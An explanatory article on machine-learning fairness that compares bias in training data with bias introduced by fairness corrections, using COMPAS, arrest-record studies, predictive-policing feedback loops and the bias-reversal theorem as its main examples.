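# Biased training data and harmful bias corrections in machine learning: which does more harm, and how to tell them apart

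## What are source-data bias and correction-induced bias?

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions about new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use these predictions to make decisions about people. A model can treat one group unfairly because the records it learned from were wrong about that group, or because a change meant to make the model fairer, either to the model itself or to its data, introduced a new error.

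Both biases can arise in COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to offend again. Researchers check the score against later arrests because nobody observes every offence, but arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who breaks the law. The score also ignores the defendant's sex, which seems fair but can overstate women's risk relative to men's. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compared scores with later records from Broward County, Florida. Women with a score of seven out of ten reoffended less than half of the time, and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. A judge who relied only on the score would detain some women who posed less risk than men who went free. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this.

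*Source-data bias* is an error in the training data that differs between groups of people and existed before any attempt to correct it. A *correction*, or debiasing intervention, is any deliberate step to reduce a bias. *Correction-induced bias* is an unfair difference or error that would not exist without the correction. If arrests overstate crime more for one group than for another, that is source-data bias. If a designer drops sex from a risk score to make it fairer and the score then overstates women's risk, that error is correction-induced. One tool can contain both biases, and from outside each may look like a gap between two groups, which makes it hard to say which does more harm.

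### From event to decision

A prediction about a defendant relies on data about earlier defendants whom judges released before trial. Each either commits an offence or does not, and police may make an arrest, which leaves a record. A designer turns the record into a *label*, the answer that the model trains on, such as "arrested again within two years". The model learns how inputs such as age and past arrests relate to the labels, then produces a score for each new defendant, which a judge reads before making a decision.

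In this chain, arrest is a *proxy label* for crime. Random errors in a proxy do little lasting damage if there are enough data. More data does not remove *label bias*, a gap between proxy and truth that is larger for one group than for another. Corbett-Davies and Goel call it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Label bias is less of a problem in lending, where the label, a missed payment, is what the bank wants to predict.

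Lending data and court data also both lack outcomes for some people. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants are arrested again only if it releases them. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem of *selective labels*. If judges never released a certain kind of defendant, the data contain no outcomes for such people. The designer must then extrapolate from other defendants or assume that the judges were right.

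Inputs can be wrong too. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrants who borrowed and repaid outside the banks, and so have a better repayment history than their files show. Wrong inputs are easier to repair than wrong labels, because a model given accurate labels and each person's group can learn that the same entry means different things in different groups. But this repair needs the group as an input, and a common bias correction removes that input.

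Even a sound score can lead to unequal decisions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants, some with a risk estimate attached. The estimate lowered the probability of jail from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones.

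Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, sort the points of entry into six:

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world itself is unequal, and the data record it correctly | Few chief executives are women |
| Representation bias | The data contain too few cases of some kind | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
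| Measurement bias | Inputs or labels are proxies that fit some groups worse | Arrest for crime |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | A blood-sugar measure used to diagnose diabetes varies with ethnicity and sex |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people concerned | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two face collections used for testing |
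| Deployment bias | People use the model for something else | Judges use a reoffending score to set the length of a sentence |

Representation and measurement bias are the usual forms of source-data bias. The list does not include corrections, which can act at any of these points.

The remedy depends on the source of the bias, as an invented story in the same work illustrates. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles and collects more pictures of women. The detector improves. A colleague whose hiring model rates women poorly also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve. The smile detector had been trained on too few pictures of women, whereas the hiring model had been trained on human ratings that were unfair to women, and the colleague had collected more of those ratings.

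### Flawed data and unwanted outcomes

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world, from societal bias, an objectionable state of the world that accurate data reflect. The data may be accurate or flawed, and people may accept or reject the result, which gives four combinations.

| | People accept the outcome | People object to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
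| Accurate data | A smile detector trained on enough pictures of both sexes works equally well for both | An image search for "CEO" returns 5% women, the true share in the Fortune 500 in 2018 |
| Flawed data | Police catch one group's offenders more often, the recorded rates happen to match, and the scores look fair | Unfair ratings teach a hiring model to pass over women |

Google changed its results for "CEO" to include more women. The change was based on a view about what a search should show, not on an error in the data, so the only way to judge it is to ask whether that view is right and what downsides the change has.

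The lower left-hand cell is easier to overlook. Suppose that 40% of one group reoffend and police catch half of them, while 25% of another group reoffend and police catch four in five. Both groups then have a recorded rate of 20%, and a check against the records would find no problem. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, warns that audits can mislead in this way if groups differ in how often their offenders are caught. Those rates could differ widely, since police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures for 2015. The presence or absence of a gap between groups therefore does not prove whether the data are flawed.

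### Measures of fairness

Suppose a court scores 100 people in each of two groups and flags some as high risk, and we later learn whether it classified each person correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Would reoffend, not flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Would not reoffend, flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Would not reoffend, not flagged | 40 | 76 |

The usual measures follow from these counts.

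| Measure | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group who would reoffend | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group whom the model flags | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | Share flagged among those who would reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among those who would not | 20% | 5% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who would not reoffend | 20% | 20% |

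*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates, which the court's model does not have. The model does satisfy *equal opportunity*, which requires equal true positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equal opportunity with a benefit in mind, such as a loan for those who would repay it. When a flag brings punishment, the people with the most to lose are those who would not reoffend, and the false positive rate measures how often they are flagged. *Calibration* requires that people with the same score have the same risk in both groups. The model meets this requirement for flagged people, 80% of whom would reoffend in either group, but not for unflagged people, of whom 20% would reoffend in group A and 5% in group B.

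No adjustment can make all these measures equal while the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Chouldechova derived a formula that explains why. With *p* for the base rate, FDR for the false discovery rate and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, it becomes

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

This gives 20% for group A (1 × 0.25 × 0.8) and 5% for group B (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8). The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the base rate.

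The formula explains a public dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, answered that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims were right. The recorded base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score whose high-risk label was equally accurate for both races had to have unequal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result. They showed that a score can have both calibration and balanced errors only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and can approximate both only if one of those conditions is approximately true.

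Demographic parity can also conflict with equal error rates. A group's selection rate equals FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR). If two groups share both error rates but differ in *p*, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means that the model selects actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with an imaginary bank where a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay their mortgages on time. The bank meets both criteria by selecting 30% of the good payers and 30% of the bad payers in each group, which is no better than choosing at random.

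A correction that closes one gap will therefore often leave or create another, and a worse result on one measure does not by itself establish correction-induced bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that unequal error rates mostly reflect real differences in risk. They would usually treat people of equal risk alike, whatever their group. That policy depends on accurate estimates of risk, and it assumes that a mistake harms everyone equally.

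### Where a correction acts

A designer can try to correct bias by changing the data, the training or the outputs. *Reweighting* changes the data by making some examples count more and others less, until group and label are no longer linked. In the invented court, 70 of the 200 people, or 35%, would reoffend. Reweighting would count each reoffender in group A as 0.7 of a person and each one in group B as 1.75, with corresponding weights for everyone else, so that both groups appear to reoffend at 35%. These weights may undo the error if the original difference came from faulty recording, but if the difference was real, the model will learn something false.

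During training, a designer can add a penalty for unequal treatment. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes another technique, in which a second model is trained to identify a person's group from the first model's predictions, and the two models together produce fairer results.

Corrections to outputs leave the trained model unchanged and usually adjust the score threshold for a decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel worked out an example from the Broward County data. If the court would otherwise detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending, the optimal way to equalise false positive rates is to detain black defendants at 17% or above and white defendants at 31% or above. The method of Hardt and colleagues also corrects outputs. It needs data on true outcomes, so a biased label would distort the correction as well as the model.

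Removing an input is a fourth common step, although *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) classes it with changes to the data. Removal often fails to hide the information, because other inputs can reveal it, as a person's neighbourhood can reveal their race. Equal selection rates do not show that removal worked either. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model may favour a group through one input and penalise it through another. The two effects then cancel out in the totals, but individuals still face different rules.

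### Language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in two phases. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next words in a vast amount of text, and it picks up the text's prejudices as well as its grammar. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. In the standard method, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes, people rank a model's answers, designers combine the rankings and use them to build a second model that scores any answer, and further training pushes the language model towards high scores. Post-training also uses sample answers, which people write or other models generate.

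Human rankings of a model's answers are also training data, and the people who make them have biases too, so the line between source data and correction blurs. An unfair pattern that enters through these rankings is correction-induced bias if the rankings were meant to reduce prejudice. If they were meant only to make answers more useful, it is source-data bias from a later set of data.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested one open model, Olmo-3-7B, across these phases with 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They counted a request as biased if at least 20 of 30 replies gave the same answer. The share of biased requests was 17.8% after pretraining and 35.8%, 46.2% and 51.5% after three successive steps of post-training. Most of the increase came from biases that disappeared when the researchers reworded the request;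 the share that remained after rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. These figures do not measure unfairness between groups, since always choosing the monarch butterfly, for example, harms nobody, but they do show that post-training can add strong biases.

### What counts as harm

Harm here mainly means wrong decisions, such as jailing a defendant unnecessarily or refusing a loan to a creditworthy borrower. Suresh and Guttag call the loss of an opportunity or resource *allocative* harm, and distinguish it from *representational* harm, which demeans a group. Their example of the second is a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records beside African American names. Such advertisements are harmful even if no lender acts on them.

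The harm from a given error rate depends on what follows from the decision. Suppose that a flag in the invented court adds twelve months in jail. People who would not reoffend then serve an average of 2.4 needless months in group A and 0.6 in group B. If the flag led to counselling instead, the people harmed would be those the court failed to flag. Severity also varies between individuals. Mitchell and colleagues contrast the refusal of a loan for an education with the refusal of a similar-sized loan for a holiday home.

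Group size also affects which group receives more wrong decisions. If group B had ten times as many members, the court would wrongly flag 40 of them and only 10 members of group A, although each member of A would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged. To count the wrong decisions caused by source-data bias, we have to compare the system's decisions with those it would have made on accurate records, but such records may not exist. For a correction, we compare them with the decisions the system would have made without it, which a designer can often find by switching the correction off.

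## How do arrest records misstate crime, and what does a model learn from them?

An offence leads to an arrest only after several steps. A victim or witness has to notice it and tell the police, or an officer has to come across it. The police then decide whether to record it as a crime and how hard to look for a suspect. An officer who finds one may make an arrest, issue a fine or give a warning. Most offences never lead to an arrest. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, estimated that US police learn of about half of violent offences and make an arrest for about one in five.

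The share of crimes missing from police records varies with the offence, the place and the people involved, which can produce label bias. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites US survey figures in which police heard of 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Some police forces have also discouraged victims from filing complaints to keep their figures for serious crime low. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes a study of Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class, while people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain.

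Police have the most influence over records of offences that nobody reports. Drug possession, unlike robbery, has no victim who can call for help and describe the offender. Police find it mainly by stopping and searching people, so the arrests depend on whom they search. Victims and witnesses supply about 80% of all crime reports and officers at the scene about 6%, but police supply a far larger share of drug reports.

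Two American surveys measure crime without relying on police records. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of households which crimes they have suffered, whether the police found out and, if the victim saw the offender, what the offender looked like. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks people about their own drug use, drug selling, drink-driving and arrests. Both surveys depend on memory and candour, and both miss many people in prison or without a home. They are still the best available check on whether arrests reflect actual offending, and the findings differ between drugs and violence.

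### Violent offences

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined two views of arrest data. People often assume that arrests overstate offending by Black Americans. Some criminologists have treated arrests for violent crime as nearly unbiased, because the racial mix of the people arrested roughly matches the mix that victims describe. The study used nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI from 2007 to 2016. It included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded by police as Black or white. Police usually record the offender's race even if nobody is caught, so the researchers could calculate what share of each group's known offences ended in arrest.

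| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Black people made up 41% of the offenders in these incidents, but at the arrest rates in the table, they would make up only about 34% of the people arrested. For robbery, the Black share would be about 63% of the people arrested, compared with 76% of offenders. Arrests in this sample therefore understated the Black share of violent offending.

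Much of the gap comes from where people live. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Black people made up 89% of the offenders in Memphis and 57% in the Nashville area. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with a white offender. Detroit affected Michigan's figures in the same way.

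The researchers then compared incidents that were alike in other recorded respects, such as the victim's injuries, the weapon, the place and the police agency. For robbery, the odds of arrest (the chance of an arrest divided by the chance of none) were about 27% higher for a white offender than for a Black one. For assaults they were only 3% to 4% higher, and for rape and murder the difference was not statistically significant. The difference also depended on the victim's race. White offenders tended to face higher odds of arrest when the victim was white, but the difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black.

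Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into assaults and robberies with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The FBI data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Most of these assaults were between people of the same race, so in either case the low arrest rates also harm Black victims by leaving more of the attacks on them unsolved.

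To account for incidents that never reach the police, Fogliato and colleagues used the victim survey in their 2023 study to estimate how likely each kind of offence was to reach them. They found that offences by Black people were slightly more likely to do so. After they allowed for unreported crime and the details of each incident, racial differences in arrest were mostly small, although white robbers still seemed more likely to be arrested. Arrests for violence therefore do not always overstate Black offending, but the evidence does not show that they generally understate it either.

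A model trained on such arrests learns where police make arrests as well as who offends. A risk score trained on Tennessee's arrest records would tend to underestimate the risk from people who resemble offenders in Memphis, because a smaller share of offences there led to an arrest. It would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, since few reported rapes end in arrest. A defendant's arrest history has the same flaw, because it omits offences that police did not solve.

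A designer who believes that arrests exaggerate violence by Black defendants may lower their scores to compensate. If arrests in that area understate that violence, the change adds to the original error, and the added error is correction-induced bias. Fogliato and colleagues warn that people who adjust a score using only arrest data could make it less accurate about offending without noticing.

### Drug offences and risk scores in Harris County

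In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) used survey data to compare men who admitted to drug offences or drink-driving. They found that the Black and Hispanic men were more likely than the white men to have been arrested. They also examined how much unequal arrest rates affect the scores that courts use.

The researchers took 10,000 people from the court records of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and calculated four risk scores for each, none of which uses race as an input. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar arrest records, and found only small gaps in their scores. But people with the same arrest record can have committed different amounts of crime, as in the earlier example where police caught offenders in one group at a higher rate than in the other.

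The researchers therefore used the two national surveys to estimate the share of offences that led to arrest, by type of offence, age, sex and race. They divided arrests by this share to estimate total offences. They then assigned the offences that had not led to arrest at random to people in the sample, giving more to those with past arrests for the same crime. Finally, they compared Black and white people with similar offence totals.

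| Risk score | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Gap, matched on estimated crime |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.11 | 7.12 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.88 | 4.65 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale (British) | 0.54 | 4.47 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.76 | 10.72 |

The gaps are percentages of each score's full range, and a positive number means Black people scored higher. The Public Safety Assessment's score for any new arrest runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.12% is about a third of a point. That would change a decision only for people close to a cut-off.

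The study simulates individual crimes and relies on some strong assumptions. It uses national arrest rates, although policing varies greatly between counties, and its main results assume that people with an arrest record committed all the offences. The Black–white gap remained when the researchers varied this assumption and several others, but the results for Hispanic people were too unstable to support a conclusion. The study also matched people on past crime and did not observe who went on to offend, so it cannot show how much the scores overstate the risk from Black defendants.

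A biased score does not always change what courts do. Zilka and colleagues cite research on Virginia, where judges adopting a risk score did not change incarceration or crime rates and had no detectable effect on racial disparities in sentencing. The judges may have mostly ignored the scores.

### The feedback loop in predictive policing

A risk score uses records of earlier policing. Predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there, can also shape the records it uses next. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but police patrolled North more in the past, so the records show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South.

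1. The software estimates from the records that 60% of crime happens in North.
2. The police send 60% of their patrols to North.
3. Officers find crime equally often wherever they go, so 60 of the next 100 crimes that they find are in North.
4. The new finds join the records, which now show 120 crimes in North and 80 in South.

The estimate is still 60%, and it now seems to be based on twice as much evidence. The result is worse if the police send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime.

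| New crimes found | Records if patrols follow the estimate (North, South) | Records if all patrols go to the top district (North, South) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 100 | 120, 80 | 160, 40 |
| 900 | 600, 400 | 960, 40 |

Under the second policy, North's share of recorded crime rises from 60% to 96%, although the districts are equally safe. The error comes from the crimes in South that no officer was there to find, not from false records.

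The best-known demonstration of this problem used PredPol, a program that several American police forces bought. PredPol treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which tend to set off aftershocks nearby. Its forecast for an area is a constant background rate plus an amount for each past crime that shrinks as the crime recedes:

predicted rate = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω* × time since the crime).

Here *μ* is the background rate, *θ* sets how many further crimes each crime is expected to trigger, and *ω* sets how quickly that effect fades. The program uses no data on race, but its only evidence of crime is the record, so it forecasts more crime where more has been recorded, whatever the reason.

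In 2016 the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published formula to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the records with their own estimate of where drug users lived, based on census data and the national drug survey. According to The Markup (2021), the program would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the simulation assumed that officers found extra crime wherever they patrolled, the forecasts for those places rose further. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum conceded that people do not always use drugs at home, but argued that homes were still a reasonable guide because about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. She also argued that the feedback loop between patrols and forecasts would arise even if the estimate of drug use were wrong.

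*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically, treating the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide which district to visit, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the visit uncovers a crime. If the districts have equal crime, the share of each colour settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and early luck, so collecting more data never shows that the districts are equal.

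If crime differs even slightly, one district eventually takes everything. Suppose that officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. When the busier district has a share *s* of the records, and so of the visits, its share of new records is

11*s* / (11*s* + 10(1 − *s*)).

This is greater than *s* whenever *s* is between 0 and 1, so the share keeps rising towards 100%. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give the busier district about 52% of them.

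The theorem describes the long run, which can take a very long time to arrive. If each district started with 100 records, the busier one would typically need about three trillion records before it received 90% of the visits. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more and when the system discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated a version in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, using estimated drug crime in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Within 1,000 simulated days, the system sent nearly all patrols to the busier area, although the true rates would have justified sending 57%.

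One proposed remedy is to discard some records of the crimes that officers find, and more of them where police patrol more. In the North and South example, police would keep the record of a crime found in North with 40% probability and one found in South with 60% probability. If they found 60 crimes in North and 40 in South, they would keep 24 records from each, which would move the estimated crime rates closer together. In simulations of PredPol, this brought the forecasts close to the true crime rates, although the forecasts still fluctuated a good deal.

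This correction changes the training data, and it assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is wherever they patrol. If they search people more aggressively in North, the filter removes the effect of extra visits but not of extra searches. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when records no longer track crime in this way.

### Crimes that victims report

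PredPol's developers objected that their product did not use drug crimes or arrests. It relied mainly on burglaries, thefts and other crimes that victims report, and a victim can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. The objection has merit, because the feedback loop became much weaker when Ensign and colleagues gave equal weight to crimes victims reported and crimes officers discovered. For the same two areas of Oakland, their formula gives the busier one 60% of patrols, when the correct share is 57%. With only the crimes officers discovered, that share had risen to nearly 100%. But this calculation assumes that victims everywhere are equally likely to report a crime.

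Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when victims in some districts are less likely to report crime than victims in others. Few surveys measure reporting by district, so they used one from Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents in 19 districts on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The researchers simulated crimes across the city, removed those that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. The predicted hot spots shifted away from districts with more crime but less reporting, towards districts with less crime but more reporting. Some places would have had too many patrols and others too few, even though the model used no arrest data.

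It is hard to predict which groups this would hurt in the United States. A study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that victims reported 44% of assaults by Black people on Black people, against 25% to 33% for other racial combinations of offender and victim, even though one might expect distrust of the police to reduce reporting in Black neighbourhoods. Police records alone are not enough to determine which groups would be hurt. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a way to find areas where reporting looks unusual compared with similar areas, but an unusual pattern does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

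### Evidence from the field

The Oakland and Bogotá results come from simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) instead used arrests from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. An algorithm chose the areas on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

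The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. If the choice of map made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 70% of the time. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime also occurred in the areas it picked. In two divisions, the ratio of arrests to crimes was about the same under both methods. In the third, it was 14.9% under the analysts and 8.5% under the algorithm.

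This study is the strongest direct evidence against the claim that predictive policing must make arrests more biased, but it only compares an algorithm with human analysts, whose own choices may have been biased. The researchers say they cannot tell whether arrests were unfair under both. They also lacked data on stops and searches. Only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public lead to an arrest, so the study could have missed a change in how officers treated people. The two methods alternated on the same streets for less than a year, so a feedback loop had little chance to develop separately under the algorithm. Two of the researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were founders of PredPol.

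Another trial casts doubt on a key assumption of the simulations, that more patrols produce many more records. Akpinar and colleagues report that officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots, and that serious violent crime in those places fell by 24% to 34%. If patrols mainly deter crime, sending more of them to a district could lower its recorded crime and so weaken the loop.

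*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with the usual alternative, hot spots policing, in which police go where recent crime has been densest. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions, varying the number of officers, the crimes covered and whether victims' reports counted. Both methods produced feedback loops, which in some cases sent too many police to white neighbourhoods. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight cases and divided police most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. But its bias grew faster, so it could become the less fair method over a longer period.

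The Baltimore simulation treated recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that took place, and gave each a 40% chance of being reported. It therefore isolates the effect of the feedback loop and leaves out any bias already in the city's records. Even so, it suggests that the harm from predictive software depends on what the software replaces, because police who gave it up would still rely on their own records.

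### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Police and border agencies still use predictive systems, and some now draw on much more than crime reports. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass information to local police, who then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. Records of offences found this way can misstate crime just as drug arrests can, because they will reflect whom the police chose to stop.

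Courts in most American states use risk scores before trial or at sentencing, as Zilka and colleagues noted in 2023. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The ban targets predictions about individuals, so it does not generally cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's.

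Campaigners and advisory bodies are asking for new rules. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). A law reform institute has urged Ontario to regulate AI across its criminal justice system (Law360 Canada, *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector*). In Britain, Liberty is petitioning for binding limits on the data that police AI may use, and for independent tests of each system before and during its use (*Demand Limits on Police AI*).

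## Does a model trained on biased data always inherit the bias?

Critics of machine learning often sum up the danger of flawed records as "bias in, bias out". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes an early case from the 1980s. A British medical school had more applicants than places, so it built a program to sort the applicants and trained it on past admission decisions. The people who made those decisions were apparently biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

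Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on biased data can end up favouring the group that a prejudiced decision-maker treated worse. The direction of the bias depends on what the model predicts and which people appear in its training data.

### A model of biased searches

Rambachan and Roth imagine police officers deciding which pedestrians to search for contraband. An officer knows *X*, the details that end up in the records, such as age and location. The officer also sees *U*, details that nobody records, such as how the person behaves. *R* is 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people, and *Y* is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not. A find is worth 1 to the officer and every search costs *c*. A prejudiced officer gains an extra *τ* from searching an African American, whatever the search turns up. Such an officer will search anyone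 for whom

E[*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*] ≥ *c* − *τR*.

The left-hand side is the chance that the person has contraband, given everything the officer knows. If *c* is 0.3 and *τ* is 0.2, the officer searches white people whose chance is at least 30% and African Americans whose chance is at least 10%.

A data scientist then trains a model to predict contraband from *X* and *R*, using only the people whom officers searched. Rambachan and Roth's first theorem says that as *τ* rises, the model's predictions for African Americans fall or stay the same, while those for white people do not change. They call this *bias reversal*, and it requires three conditions:

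- The labels are selective, so the data contain outcomes only for people whom officers searched.
- Officers apply a lower threshold to one group.
- Officers have information about risk that the data lack.

The proof compares people who look identical in the data. Call their average risk *μ*. The officer's extra information puts each person's risk above or below *μ* by some amount *U*\*, and officers search the African Americans for whom *U*\* is at least *c* − *τ* − *μ*. The model therefore predicts

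*μ* + the average of *U*\* among those searched.

Officers search the people who look most suspicious to them, so this average is usually positive and the model overstates the group's risk. More prejudice lowers the cut-off, so officers also search people with a smaller *U*\* and the average falls. If officers search everyone, the average is zero and the model's prediction is correct.

### A worked example

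Suppose half of a group have a 10% chance of carrying contraband and the other half have a 50% chance, so the group's true rate is 30%. Officers can tell the halves apart, but the model can't. Unbiased officers who search anyone with at least a 30% chance search only the riskier half. They find contraband in 50% of searches, and a model trained on their data applies that rate to the whole group. Biased officers who lower the threshold to 10% for this group search everyone in it and find contraband in 30% of searches, so a model trained on their data rates the group as less risky.

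If officers always applied the 30% threshold to a comparison group with the same mix of people, the model would give that group a predicted risk of 50%. Police who used the model to search everyone above 40% would then search the whole comparison group and nobody from the group that officers had targeted, although both groups carry contraband equally often.

The original searches still did harm, because 90% of the people officers searched only because of the lower threshold had nothing on them. Bias reversal is about what a later model learns from those searches.

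The result changes if the data scientist picks a different label, such as whether officers searched the person or whether they searched the person and found something. The second label counts everyone they did not search as innocent.

| What the model predicts | People in the data | Prediction with unbiased officers | Prediction with biased officers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries contraband | Only those searched | 50% | 30% | Bias reversal |
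| Was searched | Everyone | 50% | 100% | Bias inheritance |
| Was searched and had contraband | Everyone | 25% | 30% | Bias inheritance |

Unbiased officers search half of the group and find contraband on half of those people, which gives the 25%. With this label, biased officers produce the correct figure of 30% for the group they target. The comparison group gets 25% because nobody found the contraband in its safer half. The model then treats the targeted group as riskier, even though its estimate for that group is accurate.

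Rambachan and Roth proved in general that a model trained on either of these labels inherits the bias. With both labels, everyone is in the data and prejudice changes the recorded answers. When a model instead predicts contraband among those searched, prejudice affects only who enters the data. The medical school's program belongs in the second row of the table, because it predicted past decisions. Designers of hiring software often use past decisions as labels too. Some medical research counts untested patients as healthy, as in the third row.

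### Hiring and affirmative action

Prejudice leads to more searches of the targeted group but fewer jobs and loans for it, so in hiring and lending the group may have fewer labels. Bias reversal can still occur. Suppose that half of a group's applicants have a 50% chance of doing a job well and half have a 90% chance, and that only the hiring manager can tell them apart. If the manager hires them all, 70% of those hired will do well. If a prejudiced manager hires only the stronger half, 90% will, so a model trained on that manager's data to predict performance will rate the group more highly. A model trained to predict who was hired would instead rate the group lower, at 50% rather than 100%.

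Bias reversal makes the predictions less accurate in this example, because the group's true rate is 70%, but it made them more accurate in the search example. So a model that favours the mistreated group is not necessarily correcting an error.

By the same logic, favouring a group can bias a model against it. If a manager hires everyone from a disadvantaged group to make up for past discrimination, but only the stronger half of other applicants, the performance records will show 70% for the favoured group and 90% for the rest. Rambachan and Roth note that a model trained on data from affirmative action could inherit bias. That would be correction-induced bias, even though the correction came before the model.

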